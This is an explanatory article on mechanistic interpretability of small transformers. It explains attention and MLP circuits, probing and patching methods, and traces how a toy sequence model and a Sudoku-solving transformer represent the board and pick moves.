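# Explaining a puzzle-solving transformer from end to end: representations, attention heads and neurons

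## What an end-to-end account has to explain

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts which symbol comes next. Large language models are transformers, and so are some much smaller networks that researchers train on one narrow task, such as completing Sudoku grids, adding numbers on a clock face or finding a way through a maze. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its predictions are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it from the network's internal activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, which is that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to predict the network's behaviour,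 even on arbitrary inputs, or use the knowledge in some other way.

Most studies in the field explain part of a network, such as one component or one fact that its activations encode. An end-to-end account follows a computation from input to output and tests each step and each connection between steps. Such an account should be easiest to produce for puzzle solvers, since the rules are short, the networks are small and anyone can check the answer. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, claim an "end-to-end algorithmic account" of a Sudoku solver, though they concede that they do not fully explain why attention goes where it does. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know what the parts of a transformer do.

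### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In a chatbot a token is a word or part of a word, while in a puzzle solver it may be a digit or a move. The network first looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The result, called the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to.

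*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless another layer cancels it. Because the stream has many dimensions, layers can use different directions to pass on different information.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, the only components that move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position.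 In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero.

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, d for the number of dimensions in a query, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the head's learned matrices. Then:

- attention weight from i to j: A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d
- what the head adds at position i: the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j

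The query and key matrices appear only in the first line, and the value and output matrices only in the second. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. To justify treating them separately, they imagine running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, what a head writes is a linear function of what it reads. An explanation of a head has to cover both circuits, because someone who has worked out only the OV circuit can tell what the head writes when it attends to a given position, but not why it attends there.

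The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each MLP neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream and its input weights, then passes the result through a function that suppresses negative values. It multiplies a fixed vector by the output and adds it to the stream. A neuron can therefore detect a pattern in the stream and add information that follows from it. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them than attention.

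After the last layer, the unembedding matrix takes the dot product of the stream with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, the scores of the possible next tokens, which softmax turns into probabilities. Every component only adds to the stream, and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions from individual components, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Several of the tools below depend on this.

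### Three stages, and what "explained" could mean

An explanation of a transformer can follow the same division. The representation stage covers which facts about the problem the network encodes, and in which directions of its activations. The routing stage covers which information the attention heads move, from where to where, and why they attend there. The output stage covers how the encoded information becomes the chosen answer. These stages are a way to sort evidence, and a network need not follow them in order. An eight-layer model, for example, can move information, compute something with it and then move the result, so the stages don't correspond neatly to layers.

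An end-to-end account also has to compress the network's computation into steps that a person can follow and that still predict what the network does. A complete set of numbers is not enough. Elhage and colleagues could write out the full effect of every head in their one-layer, attention-only model as a table over pairs of tokens, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries. Asked whether they "fully understood" the model, they gave a qualified yes, comparing their understanding to that of someone who has a large database and knows what it means to query it. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables are too large for anyone to hold in their head.

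### A model small enough to see whole

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, avoid the problem by using a very small model. Its residual stream has two dimensions, so every internal state is a point on a plane, and they plot all of them.

The 12 tokens in the vocabulary are the integers 0 to 10 and "+". After a "+", the next token must be the most recent even number in the sequence; after anything else, any token may follow. The model has one layer, one attention head, 32 MLP neurons and a window of eight tokens. It was trained on 2,000 generated sequences for 20,000 steps, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The share of wrong top predictions after "+" began at about 90 per cent and stayed roughly flat for the first 7,500 steps, while the model learned how common each token is and separated "+" from the numbers. By the end of training, it was near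 zero.

In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, with positions numbered from 0 to 7, the correct answer at the final "+" is 6.

The embedding already sorts the tokens by what matters for the rule. The six even numbers are well separated at the top of the plane, the odd numbers are close together in the centre, and "+" is far from both. This spacing suits the task because the model has to distinguish a 4 from a 6, either of which may be the answer, while a 9 and a 5 are interchangeable under the rule. The position vectors run in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top. They vary less than the token vectors, so adding them moves each token only a short way and leaves the groups recognisable. Twelve tokens at eight positions make 96 possible points, and the example sequence uses eight of them.

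The next step is matching queries to keys. The queries of "+" lie close together along a line. The keys of even numbers lie on the side of the plane nearer that line and the keys of odd numbers lie far from it, so even numbers get higher scores. Because of the ladder, a given even number scores higher at a later position. The final "+" has three even numbers before it, a 4 at position 0, a 4 at position 3 and a 6 at position 4, and the 6 gets the highest score. The earlier "+", at position 2, can attend to only one even number, the 4 at position 0, because the causal mask hides everything after that "+".

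Softmax then puts most of the weight on the 6, so the head's output at the final "+" is close to the 6's value vector. (This model has no separate output matrix, so the value matrix alone is its OV circuit.) The model adds that output to the embedding of "+". The sum is a new point on the plane, which the rest of the network turns into a prediction.

To see how, Mahajne and Moldwin passed points from across the whole plane through the feed-forward layer and the unembedding, and mapped the output probabilities into decision regions. In the upper half, no digit stands out and "+" is the most likely next token, consistent with its 30 per cent frequency in the training data. The lower half is divided into zones, one for each even number, and in each zone that number gets nearly all the probability. The embeddings of "+" are in the lower half even before attention, so the token alone determines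 that the answer will be one of the six even numbers, but not which one. The value vectors are in the same order across the plane as the zones, so adding the value vector of the 6 moves the final "+" into the zone for 6. Attention moves the digits into the upper half instead, where the model makes no confident prediction.

A width of 2 makes this possible because a two-dimensional plot shows the network's entire state. Plots of wider networks have to flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, which loses information. With one layer and one head, the input to the feed-forward layer is the sum of only the embedding and the head's output, so there are no other routes to trace.

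The simplicity of this setup limits how far the explanation generalizes. Mahajne and Moldwin say that a plane would not be enough for more complex conditional rules, and they studied a single trained model with one random seed. Having only one layer also makes the model's routing easier to explain. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a two-layer model, the output of an earlier head can change the queries and keys of a later one, so that the later head's attention pattern depends on more than the tokens themselves.

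Even for this model, the account has two gaps. The decision map treats the 32 neurons as one block, so it shows the output for any input point but not what each neuron contributes. Mahajne and Moldwin also report no experiment in which they remove or swap a part to see whether the output changes accordingly. That matters less here than it would elsewhere, since anyone can read off the map what a different value vector would do. But softmax mixes the values of every visible token, so the 96 points are only the components of what the model computes, and eight slots with 12 possible tokens each make about 430 million windows. A clean picture and an error rate near zero are therefore strong evidence about typical sequences, but they don't prove the account for every sequence.

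### The tools for wider networks

Once the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions, researchers need indirect instruments. Each of them supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

A linear probe tests whether a fact can be read off the activations along one direction. Researchers collect activations x from many inputs, label each with the fact of interest (such as whether a row already contains a 3) and fit a vector w and a number b so that σ(w · x + b) gives the probability that the fact holds, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing produced many such findings between 2016 and 2019, and warns that the field still has to think carefully about what can be concluded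 from the presence of information.

A model may not use information that a probe can decode from it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the language model had just given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the patches containing objects influenced the answer even though a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, the probe worked well on those patches, but they no longer influenced the answer.

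A failed probe also proves little, because information can be present in a model without being linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that when researchers did this, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on the information. The test is only meaningful if the erasure is complete and leaves unrelated information intact.

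Activation patching directly changes a model's activations. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and that later layers use.

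*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the swap changes the conclusion. Copying an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. The guide also recommends measuring logits, because a count of correct answers misses even a large effect if it doesn't change whether the answer is correct. Sharkey and colleagues point out that patching cannot detect what the two prompts have in common, so in an example like this one it can find what separates Rome from Paris but not what tells the model that the answer is a city. They also describe a finer version, path patching, which changes only what one component receives from one other component and is therefore the natural tool for testing a join.

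Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the behaviour breaks, the network needed the component, but this doesn't show what the component computes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two further complications. Setting an output to zero can push the network into states that never occur in normal operation, a risk that averages reduce but don't remove. Backup heads may also become active only when another head is missing, which makes an important head look dispensable. Kadem and Zheng are equally cautious about attention maps, which show where a head attends, because very different attention patterns produced the same predictions in some experiments. Attention maps are a good source of hypotheses, but an intervention is needed to test whether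 a pattern matters.

Because the contributions of heads and neurons add up, direct logit attribution can project the output of any one of them onto the unembedding vectors to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. The logit lens does the same to the whole residual stream after a given layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. Mahajne and Moldwin note that their overlay of value vectors on the decision map is a similar approach. Direct logit attribution and the logit lens capture only direct effects on the output. A head in an early layer that writes something for a later head to read may be indispensable and still show no effect under either method.

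Another difficulty is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which works as long as few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder addresses this difficulty. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. When it works, people can often name the entries, but these still may not be the units that the original network computes with. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4's performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that dictionary entries do not consistently beat simple linear baselines on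 probing tasks.

### Five questions for any account

None of these tools covers a whole computation, so an end-to-end explanation of a network depends on how they are combined. The answers to five questions show how complete the explanation is.

1. What does the network represent? A good answer names the facts and the directions that encode them, and backs up the probes with an intervention.

2. Why do the heads attend where they do? An attention map restates this question. Answering it means tracing queries and keys back to what the residual stream contains, which in the "+" model is only tokens and positions and in a deeper model includes whatever earlier layers wrote.

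3. How does the network choose the answer? Somewhere the encoded facts have to become one logit that is higher than the rest. A full answer identifies the components that do this and the conditions under which they act. The decision map of the "+" model gets halfway: the function is known and the neurons behind it are not.

4. Has anyone tested the joins? A probe that works in one layer and a neuron that fires in a later one are two findings, and only an experiment can show that the neuron depends on the direction the probe found. Path patching is one such experiment. A more demanding test, which Sharkey and colleagues cite from work on image networks, is to build replacement parts by hand from the explanation, put them into the network and see whether it still works.

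5. What share of the behaviour does the account cover? Here averages can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe evidence that the set of components researchers extract for a task can match the full network well on average over a dataset and badly on individual inputs. Coverage also depends on which inputs the authors chose to study, and an explanation of the easy moves in a puzzle may have nothing to offer on the hard ones.

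## A transformer that solves Sudoku: how it represents the board

The Sudoku solver of Kniazev and Fijalkow has a residual stream of 576 dimensions, far too many to plot the way that worked for the "+" model. To learn what it encodes about a board, an experimenter has to guess which facts might be there and test for each one. The facts that can be read most cleanly are about whole rows, columns and boxes. The more obvious guess, that the network keeps track of which digit is in which cell, turned out to be a poor one.

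### Candidates, singles and guesses

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, arranged in nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells come with a digit, called a clue. The solver has to fill the others so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The 27 rows, columns and boxes are called substructures. Every cell lies in three of them and shares at least one with 20 other cells.

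The candidates of an empty cell are the digits absent from its row, column and box. For the cell in row 2, column 6 (R2C6), if the row contains 1 and 6, the column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the box contains 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only candidate is 8. R2C6 is then a naked single, and the 8 can be filled in immediately.

In the same grid, R3C7 is a hidden single. The cell has four candidates (1, 3, 6 and 8), so looking at it alone doesn't settle which digit it holds. But row 3 needs a 1, and no other empty cell in the row has 1 as a candidate, so the 1 must go in R3C7.

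These two rules are enough to solve easy puzzles. The program in Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006) applies them until they make no more progress, then searches. On one hard puzzle, the rules left 61 cells unsolved, with about 4.6 × 10^38 ways of combining the remaining candidates. The program then picks a cell with as few candidates as possible, because a guess between two digits is right half the time, compared with one time in seven for a guess among seven. It tries one digit and applies the rules again. If it reaches a contradiction, such as a cell with no candidates left, it goes back and tries another digit. It had to consider only 25 possibilities for that hard puzzle, because each guess led to many forced moves.

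### Solver traces as training text

Kniazev and Fijalkow used a solver of this kind to generate their training data. It places all available naked singles first, then hidden singles, and guesses only when it finds neither. It makes all other choices at random: which single to place first, which of the smallest candidate sets to guess in, and which digit to try. The network therefore cannot learn a fixed order of cells or digits. If a board has two naked singles, for instance, either may come next, so the best prediction divides the probability between them.

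The network learns to continue traces, which are records of the solver's moves. Each of the 729 possible placements (81 cells times nine digits), such as "put a 9 in row 3, column 5", is a single token. A trace begins with the clues and an end-of-clues token, followed by the solver's placements. A push token marks the start of a guess. A pop token marks its failure, after which the solver restores the earlier board and tries again. A success token ends the trace.

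Two features of this format make the task harder than it may look. First, the network never receives a grid, and nothing in the input marks two placements as belonging to the same row or box. Second, a pop token doesn't delete the placements from the failed guess, so the network has to discount them from then on.

The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP of 3,456 neurons. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained it on 2.7 million puzzles for six passes, which took about two hours on one Google TPU chip. They calculated the training loss only on the tokens after the clues. They cut traces off at 250 tokens, which shortened the traces of the hardest 0.9 per cent of puzzles. On 150,000 held-out puzzles, the network filled 98.4 per cent of cells correctly and got 97.5 per cent of grids entirely right.

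The design draws on two earlier studies that were mostly about performance. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of the same size (42 million parameters) on the moves of a solver that never guesses. It solved 87.18 per cent of puzzles. When they trained it to fill cells from top left to bottom right instead, it solved 7.2 per cent. When they gave the network trained in the solver's order the position of an easy cell at each step, it produced the right digit 99.02 per cent of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from picking a cell too early rather than from working out the digit incorrectly.

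Because their solver could not guess, Shah and colleagues kept only the puzzles that can be solved with seven human strategies, about 1.9 million out of a public collection of 3 million. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, added guessing and backtracking to the traces and introduced the format with one token per move. Their network solved 98.9 per cent of puzzles from the unfiltered collection. They trained it with a loss that gives credit for every valid next move, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow found the ordinary next-token loss good enough. The network under study is slightly weaker than the best of its kind, but it is a competent solver.

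### Three things to look for

All the main probes read the residual stream at the end-of-clues token, the only point in each trace where all the clues are visible and the network has not yet made a move. For each layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted linear probes on 5,120 test puzzles and scored the probes on another 1,280.

They first used 81 probes, one per cell, to predict which of the nine digits each cell held. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.8. That is far better than chance but surprisingly low, because the clues appear in the input a few tokens earlier, and each clue gives its cell and digit explicitly.

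For each of the 729 pairs of a cell and a digit, another probe predicts whether the digit is a candidate, meaning that it is still possible in that cell if the cell is empty. These probes made almost no mistakes in layers 4 to 6 but were much worse in layer 8. A person would work out whether 8 is a candidate in R2C6 from the contents of up to 20 other cells. Surprisingly, candidates are easier to read from the network than the cell contents they depend on, for which the result was 0.8.

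Shah and colleagues had already found signs of candidates in their own network. They made the network predict a digit for every empty cell, including cells it would not have chosen, and compared its highest-scoring digits with the solver's candidate set. The overlap was 93 per cent with 35 cells filled and 99 per cent with 75 filled. They call this linear probing in their abstract, but they trained no probe and read only the final logits. The method also takes the number of candidates from the solver, so it can't detect whether the network allows too many digits or too few. The comparison shows that the output reflects the candidates but doesn't locate them in the activations, as Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes do.

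The remaining probes, the presence probes, test whether digit d is already present in a substructure S (a row, column or box). There are 27 × 9 = 243 combinations of substructure and digit, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate on all of them from layer 4 to the final layer. The idea of testing for this came from a pattern in the directions of the candidate probes.

### The geometry of a candidate

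Each probe has its own vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely the probes are related. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For any given digit, the vectors for cells in the same row, column or box are clearly related, and those for cells that share two of these are even closer. If the network stored each candidate as a separate fact, the vectors for different cells would probably be roughly at right angles.

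A simple hypothesis predicts how close they should be. Suppose that for each digit there is one direction per substructure, that these directions are all orthogonal, and that they have length 1. Suppose also that the candidate vector of a cell is the sum of the three directions for its row, column and box:

v(cell) = u(row) + u(column) + u(box)

The squared length of v is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For two different cells, the dot product of their vectors counts the directions that appear in both sums, because every other product is zero. Dividing by the two lengths, √3 × √3, gives the cosine:

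- no shared substructure: 0/3 = 0
- one shared substructure: 1/3 ≈ 0.33
- two shared substructures: 2/3 ≈ 0.67

Two different cells can't share all three, since a row and a column cross in only one cell. The averages that Kniazev and Fijalkow measured are these:

| What the two cells share | Predicted | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row and box | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
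| column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| row only | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| column only | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| box only | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| nothing | 0 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

At layer 6 the fit is very good, and it also passes a test that doesn't assume the three directions have equal lengths. If the directions are orthogonal, each single-share cosine equals that direction's fraction of the squared length of the sum, so the three cosines must add up to 1. At layer 6 they add up to 1.005. At layer 3 they add up to about 1.26, and boxes contribute much more than columns, so the orthogonal sum only forms in the middle layers. By layer 8 the fit has started to worsen, and even cells with no substructure in common have slightly similar vectors.

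The sum also makes sense as a computation. For a given cell and digit, each of the three substructures contributes 1 if it lacks the digit and 0 if it contains the digit. The digit is a candidate exactly when the total is 3. If the residual stream encodes each of these absences along its own direction, projecting the stream onto the sum of the three directions gives that total, and any threshold between 2 and 3 separates candidates from other digits.

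In R2C6, the digit 8 scores 3 because it is absent from all three substructures. The digits 6 and 2 each score 2, since 6 is present only in the row and 2 only in the column. The digit 1 is in both the row and the box, so it scores 1. A single linear threshold at 2.5 picks out the 8. The 243 facts about substructures are therefore enough to make all 729 facts about candidates linearly readable, and the network doesn't have to store the candidates separately.

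The rule applies only to empty cells, because a filled cell can't take another digit even if some digits are absent from its row, column and box. A separate set of 81 probes that detect only whether each cell is filled was perfect in layers 3 to 6, so that information is available too.

The unembedding vectors, on the network's output side, have a related layout. For two placements of the same digit, the cosine between these vectors is about 0.2 if the placements share a row or column, about 0.37 if they also share a box, and about 0.07 if they share only a box. Vectors for unrelated placements are close to orthogonal. Sharing only a box matters less here than it does for the candidate vectors, so the two layouts match loosely. Training organized both ends of the network around rows, columns and boxes, even though the tokens don't explicitly mark them.

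### Why the digit in a cell was the wrong question

The presence facts also suggest why the probes for the digit in each cell reached only 0.8, but did not score much lower. If R1C1 contains a 5, then 5 is present in row 1, column 1 and the top-left box. A probe could look for digits present in all three, and the right digit would always pass, but sometimes a wrong one would too. With 5s at R1C4, R4C1 and R2C2, all three substructures of R1C1 contain a 5 while R1C1 itself holds something else. One such wrong digit is enough to make the probe choose incorrectly. This is an inference from the geometry that the probes don't establish, but it fits the results of binary probes that tested the nine digits of a filled cell one at a time. They ranked true digits above false ones 98 per cent of the time, which is compatible with a much lower rate of picking the right digit out of nine.

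In some cases, no probe could recover the digits from the presence facts. For example, a board might have 5s at R1C1 and R2C4 and 7s at R1C4 and R2C1. Swapping the 5s and 7s in these four cells leaves the same cells filled, and rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4 and the two boxes each still contain a 5 and a 7. All 243 presence facts are therefore unchanged, and so are the candidates for every empty cell. A network that encoded only those facts could not distinguish the two boards, but it would not need to distinguish them to choose the next move.

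The size of the residual stream may also matter. Its 576 dimensions are enough for the 243 presence facts to have linearly independent directions, but too few for the 729 placements. The stream could still represent the placements, since a puzzle has only a few dozen clues and rarely active features can share dimensions.

The evidence suggests that the network's summary of the board at the end of the clues is organised around substructures. Kniazev and Fijalkow go further and conclude that the network does not represent the board cell by cell. Taken literally, that is slightly too strong, because the network does encode which cells are filled, the probe for digits is right four times out of five, and each clue's own token, which later positions can attend to, still identifies a cell and a digit.

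Still, the methodological lesson seems sound. A probe can fail because of what the experimenter chose to test for, not just because the network's representation is incomplete. Cell-by-cell probes had worked well on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, so it was natural to try them here. The network represented the Sudoku board exactly, but these probes tested for information it does not need. If the analysis had stopped at their accuracy of 0.8, the natural conclusion would have been that the network represents the board only roughly and incompletely.

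A successful probe can also mislead. Someone who keeps testing new properties will eventually find one that a probe can decode, and presence is a fairly simple function of the clues. Two findings reduce this risk here: the candidate vectors matched a quantitative prediction, and the same directions appear elsewhere in the network's run.

### The same directions in later layers and later moves

From layer 4 on, presence probes fitted at one layer also work at others, so the encoding stays in place as further layers add to the residual stream. Probes fitted at the earliest layers do not transfer to other layers like this. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe a sharp transition at layer 4 between layers that build the representation and layers that use it.

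They also took the probes fitted at the end-of-clues token and applied them, without refitting, at every later step of 1,280 held-out puzzles. The mean squared error between the probe's predicted probability and the truth rose sharply as the grid filled up, and for layer 8 it approached 1, the worst possible value. But the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true case above a random false one, stayed at about 1.0 throughout for layers 4 to 7.

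The two results are compatible because the second measure doesn't depend on where the threshold is. About 40 per cent of the digits in question are still candidates at the start, but only about 10 per cent are after 30 moves. A probe with a threshold fitted to the opening position will therefore be miscalibrated later, even though its direction still separates the cases perfectly. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with the claim that the directions persist. However, the experimenter can use the right answers to reset the threshold at each step, while whatever reads these directions inside the network can't, so it remains unclear how the later layers cope with the same drift.

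In one trace, the probe for column 7 gave different results for the same board before and after a failed guess. R6C7 had two candidates, 1 and 5, and the network guessed 5. At that point the probe correctly indicated that 5 was available in column 7. Several moves later the guess led to a contradiction, and the network produced a pop token and then a new push token. The board was back to its earlier state, with no 5 in column 7, but the probe now indicated that 5 was unavailable there. After the network placed the 1, the probe again indicated that 5 was available.

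This preliminary observation comes from a single example, and nobody has traced the mechanism. If it holds up, "unavailable in the column" may describe what the direction encodes better than "present in the column" does. A probe fitted at the end of the clues can't distinguish the two, because at that point a digit is unavailable exactly when it is present. During backtracking, a digit can be unavailable without being present, and in this trace the direction followed availability. This would help the model avoid repeating a failed guess, because the same later computation that rules out digits already in the column would also rule out the failed digit.

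### Does the network use what the probes find?

To find out whether the network relies on this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the residual stream along a probe's direction and let the rest of the network run. For a substructure S and a digit d:

x′ = x − α w(S, d)

Here x is the residual stream after some layer, w(S, d) is the probe vector for "d is still missing from S", and α is a fixed number that sets the size of the edit. The edit should make the network treat d as already used in S. They call it patching, but unlike the swaps between two prompts described earlier, it takes nothing from a second run, so x′ may not resemble any state the network would reach by itself.

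R2C6 is a good test because it is the only naked single in that grid, and the network gives the 8 there a probability of nearly 1. Subtracting the direction for row 2 and digit 8 after layer 4 makes that probability fall sharply, and most of it moves to other digits in the same cell, all of them illegal. Subtracting the direction for column 6 or for the box has the same effect. The edit therefore changes which digit the network places but not which cell it fills, so separate parts of the network may handle the digit and the cell. That would be consistent with attention heads that lower the scores of used digits and neurons that boost a whole cell.

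On a board with no naked singles, the network divides its probability among several hidden singles, one of which is a 4 at R5C9. After an edit that marks 4 as used up in column 9, other correct moves gain probability, but so does a 4 at R5C8, which is wrong. The mistake is understandable because the edit makes column 9 appear to contain a 4 while row 5 still needs one, and R5C8 is next to R5C9 in that row.

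Over 300 board states, the intervention had these average effects, where the logit of the original move was 16.8 before the edit:

| Layer label | Drop in the move's logit | Top choice changed | New top choice is a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65% |
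| 6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 60% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 61% |

The effect peaks at layer 4, where the presence probes become near-perfect, as one would expect if the network reads these directions from there on. The layer numbers may not match exactly, since the labels for the effect run from 0 to 7 while the probe results go up to layer 8. A drop of 25 logits cuts the odds of the original move against an unaffected one by a factor of tens of billions, which suggests that a far smaller push would have changed the decision.

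The results in the top rows are hard to explain. At label 1, the edit changes the top choice in 95 per cent of states, even though the probes there do not yet carry over to later layers. If the representation is still being formed at that point, it is unclear why pushing along its direction works so well. The early layers may hold the same facts in a different arrangement, which later layers convert. The vector may instead stay in the residual stream and interfere with later components that read it. Or the push may be so large that almost any vector of that length would change the decision.

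A small edit can also change the top choice on some boards simply because two naked singles have nearly equal probability. The drop in the logit is more informative, and it grows by about ten between the earliest layers and layer 4. The replacement move is legal seven times out of ten, which is some evidence that the edit doesn't merely wreck the computation, since a badly damaged network would presumably produce legal moves less often. But that share is about the same in the early layers as at layer 4, so it can't show that the middle layers are special.

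The standard way to settle this is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If those barely move the logit at layer 4, the probe directions matter. If they do as much damage as the probe vectors in the early layers, the top rows of the table mean very little. The layer-by-layer results don't include this control, and Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions rests on a single patching protocol. The best evidence for a specific effect is therefore still the two worked boards, a small sample, in which the probability went to the places the rules of Sudoku would predict.

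## A transformer that solves Sudoku: from attention heads to the chosen move

Each clue has its own position in the trace, so a fact such as "row 2 already contains a 6" can reach the end-of-clues token only through attention. Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore measured where each of the 64 heads attends from that token, averaged over 6,400 puzzles. Several heads in the middle layers each concentrate on a single region of the board. One in layer 4 attends mainly to clues in columns 4 to 6, one in layer 5 to clues in rows 7 to 9, and one in layer 6 to clues in the central box.

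### Heads that specialise in a region

A different kind of Sudoku network had already shown similar specialisation. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) describes a transformer that applies a single layer 32 times and is trained on puzzles paired with their solutions. It receives all 81 cells at once, so an 81-by-81 table of weights shows how strongly each cell attends to every other. The row, column and box patterns separated into different heads when the model had three or four heads, but merged when it had fewer. Versions with more heads also learned faster.

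That network gathers information separately at each cell, while Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has to gather information about the whole board at one token. Its heads also divide the work less neatly, since two of the three described above each cover a group of three rows or columns.

Head size may be one reason for the grouping. The number of independent directions a head can write in is limited by the dimension of its value vectors. If the eight heads in a layer share the stream's 576 dimensions equally, as is standard, each has 72. Nine columns and nine digits make 81 presence facts, which is too many for one head to write independently, but three columns make only 27. Attending to fewer columns also gives each clue more weight, because a head's attention weights add up to one. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't propose this explanation, and testing it would require training networks with wider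 or narrower heads.

### What the heads write

Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to find out what a head does with the clues it attends to. They took a head that covers three columns. For each digit and column, they split the boards by whether the column already contained the digit, then averaged the head's contribution to the logits in each group.

If column 5 already contains a 7, the head lowers the logit of 7 in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in columns 4 and 6. Otherwise, the head raises that logit throughout column 5. Heads that cover rows or boxes follow the same pattern.

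Raising 7 in the neighbouring columns makes sense in Sudoku. Columns 4, 5 and 6 run through three boxes, and each box needs a 7. A box that still lacks one can't have it in column 5, so its 7 must go in column 4 or 6.

It is less obvious how a head can respond to a digit that is absent, given that it can attend only to clues that exist. A simple scheme would do it. Suppose each clue lowers its own digit in its own column by s, and raises every other combination of digit and column in the region by p. The head's contribution to digit d in column c is then:

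- if c doesn't contain d: p
- if c contains d, through a clue with attention weight a: (1 − a)p − as

With p = 1, s = 9 and five equally weighted clues, a is 0.2, so absent digits gain 1 logit and present digits lose 1. The head doesn't need to detect absent digits separately, because they are the digits whose logits no clue lowers.

By the same arithmetic, the suppression disappears as the region fills up. With ten equally weighted clues, a falls to 0.1 and the contribution to a present digit becomes 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The real heads may use a different scheme, but any head that averages over clues has to deal with this dilution or leave it to other components. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the heads at the end of the clues, before the network has placed anything, so their results don't show how the heads behave on a fuller board.

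### Removing three heads

To test whether the network depends on the heads, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of each of three heads at the end-of-clues token with its average over 1,280 held-out puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, those that would repeat a digit already in the row, column or box the head specialises in. As a control, they took the same measurement in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in.

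| Head | Its region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

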